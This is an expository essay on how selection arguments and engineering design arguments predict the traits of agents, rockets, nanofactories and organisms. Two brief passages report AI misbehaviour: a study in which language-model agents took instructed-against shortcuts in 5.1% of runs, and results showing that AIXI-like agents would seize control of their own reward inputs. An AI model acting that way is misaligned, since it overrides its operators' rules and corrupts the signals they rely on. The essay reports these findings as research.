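# Predicting what agents will be like: arguments from selection and arguments from engineering design

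## Two ways to reason about a machine that cannot yet be tested

Engineers, biologists and economists sometimes have to predict what a system will be like before anyone can examine one. There are two main ways to do this. A *design argument* uses known laws to derive what a device of a particular design would do. A *selection argument* starts from a process that keeps some systems and discards others, such as natural selection, market competition or the training of a neural network, and infers what the surviving systems will be like without assuming a particular design. AI safety research relies heavily on selection arguments because much of it concerns AI systems more advanced than any that exist. Since 2021, a few researchers have tried to turn these arguments into theorems about *agents*, which here means anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a bacterium, a trader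 or a chess program.

### A disease that has not appeared

In 2021 Adam Shimi, a researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what people want), compared the field's difficulty to that of curing a disease that has not yet appeared. A doctor attempting this would have no patients to examine or test drugs on. Shimi thought alignment researchers looked even worse off, because they were trying to solve a problem nobody had seen in a technology that had not been built yet.

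He described their trouble in terms of *epistemic strategies*, meaning ways of producing knowledge. The usual strategy in science is to model something, derive a prediction and test it. The test can be very indirect. Nobody can see a black hole, but astronomers can record the light from matter falling into one, or the gravitational waves when two of them merge, and either observation could show that a model is wrong. Researchers can't test a model this way if the machine it describes doesn't exist yet. They can still derive predictions from the model, but they have very little evidence for judging whether it is any good.

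Engineers often manage without a good model by building something, seeing how it fails, repairing it and trying again. They cannot do this with a machine that nobody has built yet. They can work on a toy version, or on an existing system that resembles the future one, and Shimi wanted people to do this. But applying the results to the future machine requires an argument that the two are alike in the respects that matter, and more work on the toy version will not by itself supply that argument. Shimi also worried that a sufficiently advanced AI might be dangerous enough to leave only one attempt.

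A neuroscientist replied to Shimi that ordinary research is less orderly than this. Brains exist, but people who study them often don't know which features to measure, and they too extrapolate from simple laboratory tasks to complicated situations. Shimi mostly agreed, but compared his own field to treating a neurological illness with access only to the brains of very old species in the human lineage. The difference between the two kinds of research seems to be one of degree, but a large one. *No one size fit all epistemic strategy* argues more generally that a strategy that works in one field may not work in another, and that Popper, Kuhn and Feyerabend paid too little attention to this, despite their contributions to the philosophy of science.

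### What a design shows and what selection shows

The designer of a delivery robot might specify a battery that holds 1,000 watt-hours and a motor and frame that use 20 watt-hours per kilometre, and conclude that the robot will travel 50 kilometres on a charge. If the physics is sound and such parts exist, she knows before building anything that a robot with that range is possible. She still does not know whether anyone will build it, or whether the robots that companies end up selling will resemble it.

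*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) draws the same distinction in control theory. Older results show that an agent with only a partial view of its surroundings can act optimally by keeping a *belief state*, a set of probabilities for the situations it might be in. These results are constructions, which establish that one good way of building such an agent exists but leave open whether a good agent could do without a belief state.

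A delivery firm ranks its human couriers by average delivery time, dismisses the slowest tenth every month and hires replacements more or less at random. After two years, an outsider who had never met the remaining couriers could predict that they rarely take long detours. The prediction depends on whether the ranking really tracks speed and whether the firm really dismisses the slowest couriers, not on how any courier finds her way. If those premises hold, the conclusion is at least likely, and with stronger premises one might prove it.

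A design is the reply to someone who thinks no machine could do a certain thing. If they accept that the machine is possible but doubt that anybody would end up with one, the reply is an argument from selection.

Both kinds of argument rely on *idealisations*, assumptions that are deliberately false or simplified. The designer neglects the wind, and the outsider may suppose that the firm goes on dismissing people for ever or that the surviving couriers are perfect. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, defended such assumptions in a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He described an ideal agent as a limiting case that real agents approach, humans more closely than bacteria, and both far more closely than a rock. He added that when a real agent does not fit the mathematics of the ideal one, this is a strong hint that something is wrong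 with the mathematics. That condition matters because without it, no evidence could count against an idealisation.

### Wentworth's programme

Wentworth came to the subject partly through bacteria. *E. coli* swims towards sugar by tracking whether the concentration is rising. If it is, the bacterium keeps going; if not, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Wentworth told AXRP that biologists explain this in terms of information and decisions, but their mathematical models contain only chemical dynamics, with no term for a goal or a belief. The same gap exists on a larger scale in neural networks. People describe a network as trying to do something, but they can inspect only an enormous array of numbers.

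Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Theorems*, proposed approaching the gap by proving what kind of agent a selection process will produce. He wanted to find the agent's *type signature*, a term he borrowed from programming, which covers three things: the agent's main parts, what passes between those parts and between them and the world, and how the parts are physically represented. A courier's parts, for example, might include a street map or only a list of memorised routes, and the map might be in her head, on her phone or on a slip of paper. A selection theorem normally assumes some parts of the type signature and derives others.

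He thought several old results already qualified, including the coherence theorems, which give conditions under which an agent acts as if maximising expected utility, and the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's money to bet. In his companion post *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, he fits such results into the framework and notes that they usually leave the selection implicit. A theorem can count without mentioning selection if it states a property of the best agents or of most good ones, but the reader then has to supply a reason why anything would favour those agents.

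Wentworth expected good enough theorems of this kind to get researchers most of the way through the hardest parts of alignment. One difficulty is that people who want an AI to respect human values do not know what sort of thing those values are. Natural selection produced human minds, so a theorem about selected agents might help answer that. Another is that training a network could produce an agent inside it with its own goals. Researchers might use a theorem to work out which kinds of training make this likely and what to look for in the network's internals.

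*How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* (2022), also by Wentworth, describes a more practical use. People who study the insides of neural networks have to redo much of their work whenever a new design comes along. With the right theorem, they could find a structure in one network, trace it back to the feature of the training environment that produced it, and then predict where the same feature should have produced a similar structure in another network. Wentworth acknowledged that nobody had such theorems.

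A reader who reviewed *Selection Theorems* compared its ambition to a classic result about sorting. There are n! possible orders of n items. Each comparison has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders, and any method that sorts by comparing pairs therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case. For ten playing cards, that means at least 22. The bound holds even for methods and hardware that nobody has invented yet, and Shimi's doctor lacks this kind of knowledge. The comparison somewhat overstates the reach of selection theorems, because the sorting bound covers every method that sorts by comparing pairs, while a selection theorem covers only the agents that survive and requires that something actually do the selecting.

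### The three parts of a selection theorem

Later in 2021, Shimi divided Wentworth's proposal into three components: a selection pressure, a class of environments, and a condition that agents must meet to be selected. A *selection theorem* is a proof that, for a given selection pressure and class of environments, the selected agents have a stated property, with certainty or with high probability.

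Authors can specify the selection pressure in two ways. A *selection mechanism* is an actual process, such as the firm's monthly dismissals, natural selection, or gradient descent (which adjusts a neural network step by step to reduce its errors). A *selection criterion* is an abstract condition with no process attached, for example that no courier remains who takes a longer route when a shorter one was available. Every mechanism implies some criterion, but a criterion can be stated without a mechanism, and then whoever uses it must explain why anything would enforce it. It is also easy to write the conclusion into a criterion. If the criterion were that no courier remains who fails to consult her map, the theorem that surviving couriers have maps would be trivial.

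The *environment class* is the set of situations over which selection acts. For the couriers, it is the addresses they serve and the state of the roads. The environment class is a premise of the theorem, so changing it can change the result, and Shimi complained that Wentworth's wording did not make this role clear enough. Suppose the firm delivers from one depot to ten addresses on streets that never close. A courier can memorise ten routes and keep her job indefinitely. If parcels go between any two addresses and streets close without warning, she will soon lose her job if she relies on ten memorised routes. Selection can only remove a weakness that some situation in the class exposes. Nayebi makes the same point about his own theorems, which cannot show that an agent must track distinctions its tasks never test.

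The last component is the conclusion, and here two more terms help. An agent's *policy* is the rule that maps its situation, and its goal if it has been given one, to an action: where the courier is and where the parcel must go determine her next turn. Her *regret* is how far she falls short of the best possible performance on the same task. Nayebi uses a normalised version,

regret = 1 − V / V*,

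where V is the agent's probability of success and V* is the highest probability any policy could reach. If the best conceivable courier would deliver 95% of parcels on time and this one delivers 76%, her regret is 1 − 0.76/0.95, or 0.2.

A *behavioural constraint* is a conclusion about what the agent does or can do, for instance that surviving couriers have low regret on every delivery in the city. A *structural constraint* is a conclusion about how the agent is built inside, for instance that surviving couriers carry a street map, which they keep apart from the day's list of parcels and consult for any destination. The two are easy to confuse. A courier who can get from anywhere to anywhere, whichever streets are closed, must have a lot of information about the street plan in some form. She therefore has a *world model* in the weak sense of information from which one could predict the effects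 of her actions on her surroundings, but she need not have anything laid out like a map.

Shimi judged that the theorems that existed in 2021 established only behavioural constraints. Researchers tended to work backwards, starting from a behaviour and looking for a criterion that only this behaviour would satisfy. Such a theorem is much more informative about the criterion than about what a real selection pressure will produce. Wentworth wanted theorems about structure, which are harder to prove because there may always be an exception. A courier with an extraordinary memory could learn a separate route for every pair of addresses and every combination of closures, and the firm's ranking would not distinguish her from a colleague with a map. Shimi concluded that structural theorems can only be probabilistic. They can show that most of the agents a mechanism favours will have the structure.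 Proving even this requires showing that agents with the structure are easier for the mechanism to find, more numerous, or more likely to appear in the sample it draws.

In *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Wentworth expected real selection processes to settle on designs that are *broad*, meaning that small changes to the design do little damage, and *robust*, meaning that small changes to the environment do little damage. Mutation and gradient descent both move by small steps, so they have trouble reaching a very good design if all similar designs are bad. The couriers show why this might favour maps. A courier with a map can find a way round if she forgets one street, and can adjust if the council makes a street one-way, whereas a courier who has memorised a sequence of turns is lost if she forgets one. This is a reason to expect structure, but it is far from a proof.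 Nayebi has since proved that agents with low enough average regret must remember the differences between past situations that call for opposite and confident choices. His result doesn't establish how that information is laid out in memory.

### What structure would give back, and at what price

Shimi cared about structural constraints because they would give researchers some of the knowledge an engineer normally has about how a machine works. An engineer who knows a machine's parts can say how it is likely to break and where to intervene. If the firm knows only that its couriers arrive on time, it can't predict much about how they will fail. If it knows that they rely on maps, it can predict that they will all go wrong in the places where the map is out of date, and it can issue new maps. Likewise, a proof that some kind of training usually produces a separate world model would let researchers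 predict more precisely how a future system might go wrong, and design safeguards around the world model before the system exists. They could also look for such a model in present-day networks.

The price lies in the environment class. To prove that couriers without maps fail, it helps to assume plenty of variety, with parcels between any two addresses and every street liable to close. The more variety there is, the more chances a courier without a map has to come unstuck, and the easier the proof becomes. But anyone who applies the theorem to a real firm must then show that its couriers meet all that variety, and in a town where the same three streets flood every winter they do not. Shimi's advice was to assume as small a class as will still let the selection do its work. (He also listed ways to attack each step of such an argument.)

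Nayebi's theorem for agents that can observe their whole environment has a demanding premise. It assumes that the agent has low average regret on a family of artificial bets covering every combination of starting state, action and next state. This is like the firm quizzing each courier on every turn at every junction. If a courier did well, the firm could reconstruct an approximate street plan from her answers alone. The theorem does not establish whether a given AI system would do well on such a quiz, which is an empirical question.

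### Since 2021

These arguments were mostly about AI more capable than people across the board, which does not yet exist, but researchers can test some of the predictions on the capable AI agents that do. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) studied instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means of achieving them, such as resources or protection from shutdown. They gave ten language models computer tasks with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, which the instructions usually forbade. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. The study records the models' behavior without claiming to explain it. There is less evidence about how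 agents are structured internally. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rates the evidence on world models in language-model agents as sparse, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes such components as usually scattered across prompts, network weights and outside tools, where they are hard to inspect.

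## Spaceflight and molecular machines: engineering analysis before construction

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published an equation that relates a rocket's speed to the propellant it burns. No rocket reached orbit until 1957, so for 54 years the case for orbital flight rested on design arguments. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, later tried to turn this kind of reasoning into a general method, which he used to argue that people could one day build factories that assemble products molecule by molecule. Nobody has built one, and experts still disagree about whether anyone could.

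### The rocket equation

A rocket accelerates by throwing part of its own mass backwards. Suppose a rocket of mass m throws out a small mass of exhaust, dm, at a speed u relative to itself. The total momentum of rocket and exhaust stays the same, so the rocket gains a small speed dv such that

m dv = u dm.

Each gain in speed therefore equals u times the fraction of its mass that the rocket has just thrown away. Adding up these gains from the loaded mass m₀ down to the empty mass m₁ gives

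Δv = u ln(m₀ / m₁), or equivalently m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv/u).

A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7.8 km/s. Gravity and air resistance reduce the rocket's speed by roughly 1.6 km/s on the way up, so it needs about 9.4 km/s in all. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives exhaust at about 4.4 km/s, so the rocket must weigh e^(9.4/4.4), or about 8.5, times as much at launch as it does once its propellant is gone. If it weighs 100 tonnes on the launch pad, 88 of them are propellant, and the engines, tanks and cargo together can weigh only 12.

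The equation also rules out some rockets. Gunpowder exhaust leaves at around 1 km/s, which puts the ratio at about 12,000, and no casing can hold anywhere close to that many times its own weight in powder. Tsiolkovsky proposed liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen instead.

Even with hydrogen, the 12 tonnes left for tanks, engines and cargo may be too little. If the tanks and engines weigh 15% as much as the propellant, they come to 13 tonnes, and the rocket can't reach orbit even without cargo. If the designer splits the same 100 tonnes into two stages that each supply half the speed, the rocket can drop the first stage's empty tanks and engines before the second stage fires. With the same fuel and materials, it can then put about 6 tonnes of cargo into orbit.

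Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) quotes Drexler as saying that engineers of the early 20th century understood the physics of rockets and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. They lacked the metalworking and experience to build a vehicle of that size, but those who studied the question were still confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit.

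Engineers still had to learn a great deal by testing, because the equation describes the engine with one number, u, and has no term for whether the engine will hold together. In the 1960s the flame in the F-1, which powered the first stage of NASA's Moon rocket, sometimes oscillated violently enough to destroy the engine. Engineers had no adequate theory of this, so they tried one injector design after another and set off small bombs inside the running engine to see whether the flame would become steady again. They also had to find materials that could withstand the heat, and guidance systems that could keep a tall rocket pointing the right way as its tanks emptied. In the first American attempt to launch a satellite, in December 1957, the rocket rose about a metre, lost thrust and exploded.

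### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method *exploratory engineering*, or *theoretical applied science*. *My Critique Of Drexler*, by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes a passage in which Drexler credits Tsiolkovsky with using the method a century earlier. LessWrong's *Exploratory engineering* distinguishes it from ordinary engineering by its purpose, which is to understand what some future factory could produce rather than to make a product now.

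A commercial designer has to consider cost, current tools and competitors. An exploratory engineer can ignore these and choose the design that is easiest to analyse, even if it is heavy and wasteful, because one workable design is enough to show that the machine is possible. Drexler contrasts this with science in a passage reproduced on the blog Farnam Street. He says that if scientists have several plausible theories, all but one must be wrong, whereas engineers with several workable options are sure of success. He adds that scientists want precise predictions, which are easily proved wrong, while engineers want a wide margin of safety.

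Drexler set out the rules in an appendix to his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), and Phoenix quotes the main ones in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*. The analyst rejects any device that would violate the second law of thermodynamics or that needs a material stronger than those that experiment or accepted physical models describe. The aim is only to find "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". If the analyst has been too cautious, the real technology will be better than predicted and the claim still holds. Nick Szabo's *Theoretical Applied Science* adds that the method excludes wormholes, because they rest on physics that is too new, and forecasts of much better weather prediction, because they assume that scientists will find a theory they do not yet have.

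The device Drexler analysed is a *nanofactory*, a machine perhaps the size of a desktop in which conveyors and tiny arms bring reactive molecules together at chosen spots. He calls this way of doing chemistry *mechanosynthesis*. One obvious worry is that heat makes everything on this scale jiggle, and *Nanosystems* has a whole chapter on the problem. In the simplest case, an arm behaves like a spring of stiffness s, and its tip strays from its intended position by a typical distance of

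σ = √(k_B T / s),

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, which is less than a seventh of the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. An arm a hundred times softer strays by 0.2 nanometres, more than a whole bond length, and could not reliably pick out one atom from its neighbours. This is a good reason for Drexler to specify stiff, diamond-like parts. Such parts are also easier to calculate with than floppy ones.

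Drexler explained his safety margins in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). A conveyor that moves at 10 centimetres per second and carries parts one nanometre apart could deliver 100 million parts per second. He cut this by a factor of 100, to one million operations per second, to allow for everything else the factory has to do. He calculated that a metre-scale nanofactory could still make the parts for another nanofactory in about 1,000 seconds, given enough energy and cooling.

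*Nanosystems* proposes that a nanofactory could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, and a rough calculation shows where such a large claim comes from. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. A device that adds one atom per operation at the reduced speed would place 10¹⁰ atoms in that time, so the job needs 5 × 10¹⁵ devices. If each were a cube 100 nanometres across, together they would fill a teaspoon, leaving plenty of room in the factory for conveyors and cooling, which would take up much more space.

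The factor of 100 allows for a lot of friction and overhead, but it doesn't help if the arm makes the wrong molecule. The best-known objection to Drexler was about that problem.

### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In a 2001 article, he wrote that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers" (quoted by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded). He argued that several atoms move at once in a chemical reaction, in a space about a nanometre across, and that controlling each of them would take several fingers. The fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of an atom they had picked up.

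Two years later, *Chemical & Engineering News* published the two men's letters debating the issue as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by its editor, Baum (2003). Drexler replied that none of his proposals had such fingers. His arms would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours without being held. He pointed out that enzymes do precise chemistry without fingers, and so do ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins.

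Smalley thought this undermined Drexler's proposal. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water, and that living things have never made a silicon crystal or steel. He asked Drexler to describe any equally precise chemistry he had in mind that worked without water.

Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Controlling the positions of molecules would replace much of what a solvent does in ordinary chemistry and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or aim for a different product.

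In his last letter to Drexler, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He argued that the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space with many dimensions, and that an arm pushing along a few of them cannot control motion along the rest. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

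Drexler seems to have been right that his proposals didn't need the fingers. The objection about the list of reactions is much stronger. It concerns how many reactions actually work, which he and Smalley couldn't settle by letter. Establishing a lower bound on what molecular machines could do requires only enough reactions to make useful parts. But a factory that can build another factory needs reactions for every kind of part it contains, and for these Drexler had calculations and parallels in ordinary chemistry but no working system.

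### Where the claims stand

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed the question in about 2015 and found no scientific consensus. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had examined Drexler's calculations without identifying a specific technical flaw, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such systems. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive. It said it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible, though its few pages on the subject seem to address Drexler's earlier, looser proposals. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed generally found some form of the technology plausible in principle, though one, the physicist Philip Moriarty, expected it to work only with a limited range of materials.

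Phoenix, who worked for an organisation that promoted the study of molecular manufacturing, argued that scientists should either find a specific error in the work or say "I don't know". This is fair, but a calculation can be free of errors and still leave out an important effect, and people usually discover such effects by building something. Tsiolkovsky was in a much better position than Drexler, because gunpowder rockets had been flying for centuries and nobody doubted that a rocket could propel itself. Drexler could point to the molecular machines in living cells, but these are soft and work in water. He could also point to IBM's researchers, who had used a microscope to arrange individual atoms on a surface to spell the company's name. That showed control over the position of atoms, but only very slowly and on a very small scale.

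In 1981, Drexler proposed starting with designed proteins, which could then serve as the first molecular machinery. Drexler (2024) argued in *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology* that deep learning's successes in protein engineering had opened this path. Those successes bear on the first step, but the physicist Richard Jones, another of Open Philanthropy's interviewees, had doubts about a later one, in which soft machines made of biological materials build the hard, dry ones that *Nanosystems* describes.

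### What aircraft designers know

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian of technology, asked in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) what aircraft designers needed to know besides physics. Designers start from an *operational principle*, an account of how a device's parts work together to achieve its purpose. George Cayley supplied one for the aeroplane in 1809, when he proposed holding up a weight by using an engine to drive a surface through the air. This separated lift from propulsion, while inventors with flapping wings had tried to get both from the same motion.

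Designers also need criteria, preferably numerical ones. Early pilots could say that an aeroplane handled well, but that was too vague to design to. Over about 25 years, American engineers and test pilots turned such remarks into specifications, including how hard the pilot should have to pull on the stick for each unit of acceleration. Other knowledge came from measurement. William Durand and Everett Lesley spent ten years at Stanford testing systematically varied model propellers in a wind tunnel, because no theory was good enough for designers to choose a propeller by. Vincenti adds the practical considerations that designers learn from production and use. Much of what engineers know about how machines fail comes from the same experience.

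A design argument made before construction lacks most of this. Tsiolkovsky and Drexler each had an operational principle and some physics, but test data and known failures could come only from building things.

### Why agents were harder

Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard tried to apply Drexler's method to AI in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). They needed a design exact enough to reason about, so they chose variants of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable way the universe might be, gives simpler ones more weight, updates on what it observes and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so they considered only finite versions.

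Researchers could derive behaviour from this design. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed in 2011 that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would take control of their own inputs to maximise their reward, much as rats stop eating to keep pressing a lever that stimulates their brains' reward circuits. Hibbard found conditions under which an agent would avoid this, such as judging outcomes by its own model of the world rather than by an incoming reward signal.

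Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged that such models might never lead to useful designs. This matters more for their argument than it would for a rocket engineer's. Tsiolkovsky's equation applies to rockets whatever their design, because they all throw mass backwards. The results about AIXI apply only to systems that choose actions in roughly the same way as AIXI, and nobody knew whether advanced AI would. Researchers had no agreed operational principle for agents in general. For example, a chess program searches through possible moves, a bacterium compares the current sugar concentration with the level a moment earlier, and today's AI agents use networks first trained to predict text.

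The people who build these networks choose the general layout, the data, the score that training should improve and the procedure for improving it. Training then sets billions of numbers, which make up most of the working parts. One can still make design arguments about the layout, for example to work out how much computation a network performs for each word it produces. But what the network will try to do depends mostly on the numbers, which nobody specified.

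Aircraft engineers also sometimes used things they couldn't explain. Vincenti describes how Consolidated Aircraft adopted a wing for its B-24 bomber because it did surprisingly well in a wind tunnel, though the theory behind it was obscure. But the company's engineers knew it was a wing and knew which forces to measure.

Drexler told Open Philanthropy that soft nanotechnology is difficult to design but fairly easy to make, while hard nanotechnology is easy to design but nobody can make it yet. AI has a similar split. AIXI can be defined in a few lines of mathematics but cannot be run, while companies routinely train large networks without being able to predict what will be inside them. Safety margins do not transfer well to AI. Drexler could divide a speed by 100 and still have a claim worth making, but a claim about an agent's goals has no obvious quantity to divide.

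The method is still useful for asking what an advanced AI might be able to build. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* recommends this use and gives the example of Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, who started from a published design for self-replicating space probes and worked through the physics of launching them. When Drexler discussed the future of AI in his 2018 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, he started from the research and development that produces AI systems rather than from the design of an agent. He described that work as a collection of fairly narrow technical tasks and argued that developers would automate more and more of them.

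## Living organisms: predicting traits from natural selection

Biologists have tested selection arguments for longer than anyone else. If they know what natural selection favors in a species, they can try to work out what its members should be like, and unlike Shimi's doctor, they can then check whether they are right. Their usual tool is the *optimality model*. A biologist lists the forms a trait could take, works out how each would affect an organism's *fitness* (roughly, the number of descendants it leaves), and predicts that the fittest form will have spread through the population. Some of these predictions have been remarkably accurate, but biologists disagree about how often to expect such accuracy.

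### Hamilton's sex ratios

Many species produce about as many sons as daughters, and Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930. Every offspring has one mother and one father. If males are scarce, the average male therefore has more offspring than the average female, and parents who produce extra sons get more grandchildren. This tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The reverse happens when females are scarce, so the population settles at equal numbers, provided sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

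Fisher's argument assumes that a son competes for mates with males from the whole population. In 1967 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out what happens if he competes mainly with his brothers. This can happen in the wasps that pollinate figs. One or more females crawl into a fig, lay their eggs and die. Their offspring mate inside the fig, and then only the young females fly off to find another. If a mother lays alone, a few sons can fertilise all her daughters. Any further sons would only compete with their brothers, so she would have more grandchildren if she produced daughters instead. She can control the sex of her offspring because a fertilised wasp egg becomes a female and an unfertilised egg becomes a male.

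Suppose that n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in each fig. Ordinary mothers produce a share s of sons, and one unusual mother produces a share x. Her success, per egg, is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons fertilise:

W = (1 − x) + x · [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)] / [x + (n − 1)s].

The fraction is the number of females per male in her fig. If s is stable, no mother can gain by departing from it slightly, so the slope of W must be zero at x = s. Differentiating gives

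−1 − 1/n + [(1 − s)/s] · [(n − 1)/n] = 0, and therefore s = (n − 1)/(2n).

With two mothers the favoured share of sons is 25%, and with ten it is 45%. As the number of mothers grows, the share approaches Fisher's 50%. With one mother the formula gives zero, which biologists take to mean just enough sons to fertilise her daughters, who would otherwise have nobody to mate with.

In an example, two mothers share each fig and each lays 100 eggs. A mother's score is the number of her daughters plus the number of females her sons fertilise. If every mother in the population produces 50 sons, each scores 50 for each part, or 100 in total. A mother who produces only 25 sons has 75 daughters, and her sons fertilise a third of the 125 females in the fig, so she scores about 117. Her neighbour scores about 133, but nearly all the other mothers who produce 50 sons are in other figs and still score 100,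 so the habit of producing fewer sons spreads. Once every mother produces 25 sons, each scores 150. A mother who then switches to 15 sons scores 145, and one who switches to 35 scores about 147.

### How well the wasps fit

*Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical figures for fig wasps, which are close to Hamilton's.

| Mothers in the fig | Share of sons from the formula | Typical share in fig wasps |
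|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 40% |
| Many | close to 50% | about 50% |

The perfect match for two mothers is probably partly luck. When siblings mate, a mother wasp is more closely related to her daughters than the simple formula assumes. A later version of the model accounts for this with the formula (n − 1)(2n − 1)/[n(4n − 1)], which predicts 21% for two mothers and 35% for four. The more realistic model therefore fits these figures slightly less well.

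Still, Hamilton's theory gets this close with only a few lines of algebra. Greeff and Kjellberg (2022), in *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems*, report that biologists regard the fit between predicted and observed sex ratios as a triumph. The theory has also done well with parasitoid wasps, whose young feed on other insects, and *Beyond sex allocation* credits it with "enormous predictive success" there. Several wasp species, however, produce even more daughters than it predicts. Iritani, West and Abe (2021), in *Cooperative interactions among females can lead to even more extraordinary sex ratios*, showed mathematically that cooperation between related females could account for the difference.

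Wang, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps*, found that mothers in five species produce a larger share of sons in crowded figs without needing to estimate how many rivals are present. Females lay most of their sons first. When the researchers killed mothers after one hour of laying, 66% to 70% of the offspring were male, compared with 14% to 21% over a full lifetime. In a crowded fig each mother lays fewer eggs, and the eggs she doesn't lay would mostly have been daughters, so the share of sons rises.

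Hamilton's model describes what mothers do and was not meant to reveal this mechanism. But anyone who inferred from the good fit that wasps of these species count their rivals would have been wrong, and would also have mispredicted what happens when something other than crowding cuts a mother's laying short. If she were alone, a wasp that counted rivals would produce few sons, whereas a real wasp whose laying is cut short leaves mostly sons.

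### Calculating first and evolving afterwards

Hamilton already knew that many species with local mating produce mostly daughters. Bacteria allow a stricter test because they reproduce fast enough for researchers to calculate the optimum first and then watch evolution happen.

Erez Dekel and Uri Alon did this in 2005 with *E. coli*, which uses the lac proteins to feed on lactose. Making these proteins takes resources that the cell could have used to grow. Dekel and Alon measured how much this slows growth by making cells produce the proteins when there was no lactose to digest. They then measured how much the proteins speed up growth at different lactose concentrations. *Optimality and evolution of transcriptionally regulated gene expression* explains that both effects increase with the amount of protein, so each lactose concentration has one amount at which the cell grows fastest.

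*Intrinsic adaptive value and early fate of gene duplication* gives a version with numbers fitted to experiments. If x is the lactose concentration in millimoles per litre (mM), and y is the amount of the main lac enzyme relative to the ancestor's full output, then

benefit = 0.17 y x / (0.40 + x) and cost = 0.036 y / (1.80 − y),

both as fractions of the cell's growth rate without lactose. The cost shoots up as y approaches 1.80, where the cell would have nothing left for anything else. Setting the slope of benefit minus cost to zero gives the best amount,

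y = 1.80 − √[0.0648 (0.40 + x) / (0.17 x)].

The best amount for the cell to make is zero below about 0.05 mM of lactose, 42% of the ancestor's full output at 0.1 mM, almost exactly 100% at 0.6 mM, and 116% at 5 mM.

Dekel and Alon then kept populations at fixed lactose concentrations, repeatedly moving a small sample into fresh liquid so that the fastest growers took over. They also added a chemical that kept the lac genes switched on, so cells could change their output only by mutation. The populations evolved to about the predicted levels, which took 300 to 500 generations according to *Systems biology of lactic acid bacteria*. That speed is plausible given the equations. At 0.1 mM, a cell with the best amount grows only about 1.4% faster than one at full output, but over 500 generations this would multiply its numbers more than a hundredfold relative to the other cell's.

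In a more ambitious study in 2002, Rafael Ibarra, Jeremy Edwards and Bernhard Palsson used flux balance analysis to model the whole metabolism of *E. coli*. In this method, the researcher lists the cell's known chemical reactions and requires the cell to make each intermediate substance as fast as it uses it up. This condition is written S v = 0, where v is the list of reaction rates and S is the table of what each reaction consumes and produces. The researcher also limits how fast the cell can take in food and oxygen, and a computer then finds the reaction rates that give the most growth within those limits.

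On glycerol, *E. coli* grew more slowly than the model predicted. Either the model was wrong or the bacteria had not yet adapted to glycerol. Incomplete adaptation is an easy excuse for a failed prediction, but Ibarra and his colleagues tested it by keeping the bacteria on glycerol for 40 days, or about 700 generations. In repeated runs, the growth rate rose to the predicted value. According to *Current Understanding of the Formation and Adaptation of Metabolic Systems*, this suggests that incomplete adaptation explains some of the failures of such models.

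Later experiments gave more mixed results. *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* finds that these predictions work better when the ancestor starts far from the optimum, as *E. coli* did on glycerol. The same study examined seven populations that had evolved on lactate for about 900 generations. Their growth rate had more than doubled, and they had moved closer to the model's best way of turning lactate into growth. But six of the seven were further than their ancestor from the best available compromises between several goals, such as growth and energy production.

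A population can also stop improving before it reaches a limit. *Cumulative Number of Cell Divisions as a Meaningful Timescale* compares experiments in which *E. coli* on glycerol levelled off at a growth rate of 0.64 per hour, while strains that evolved with a chemical that causes mutations reached 0.74.

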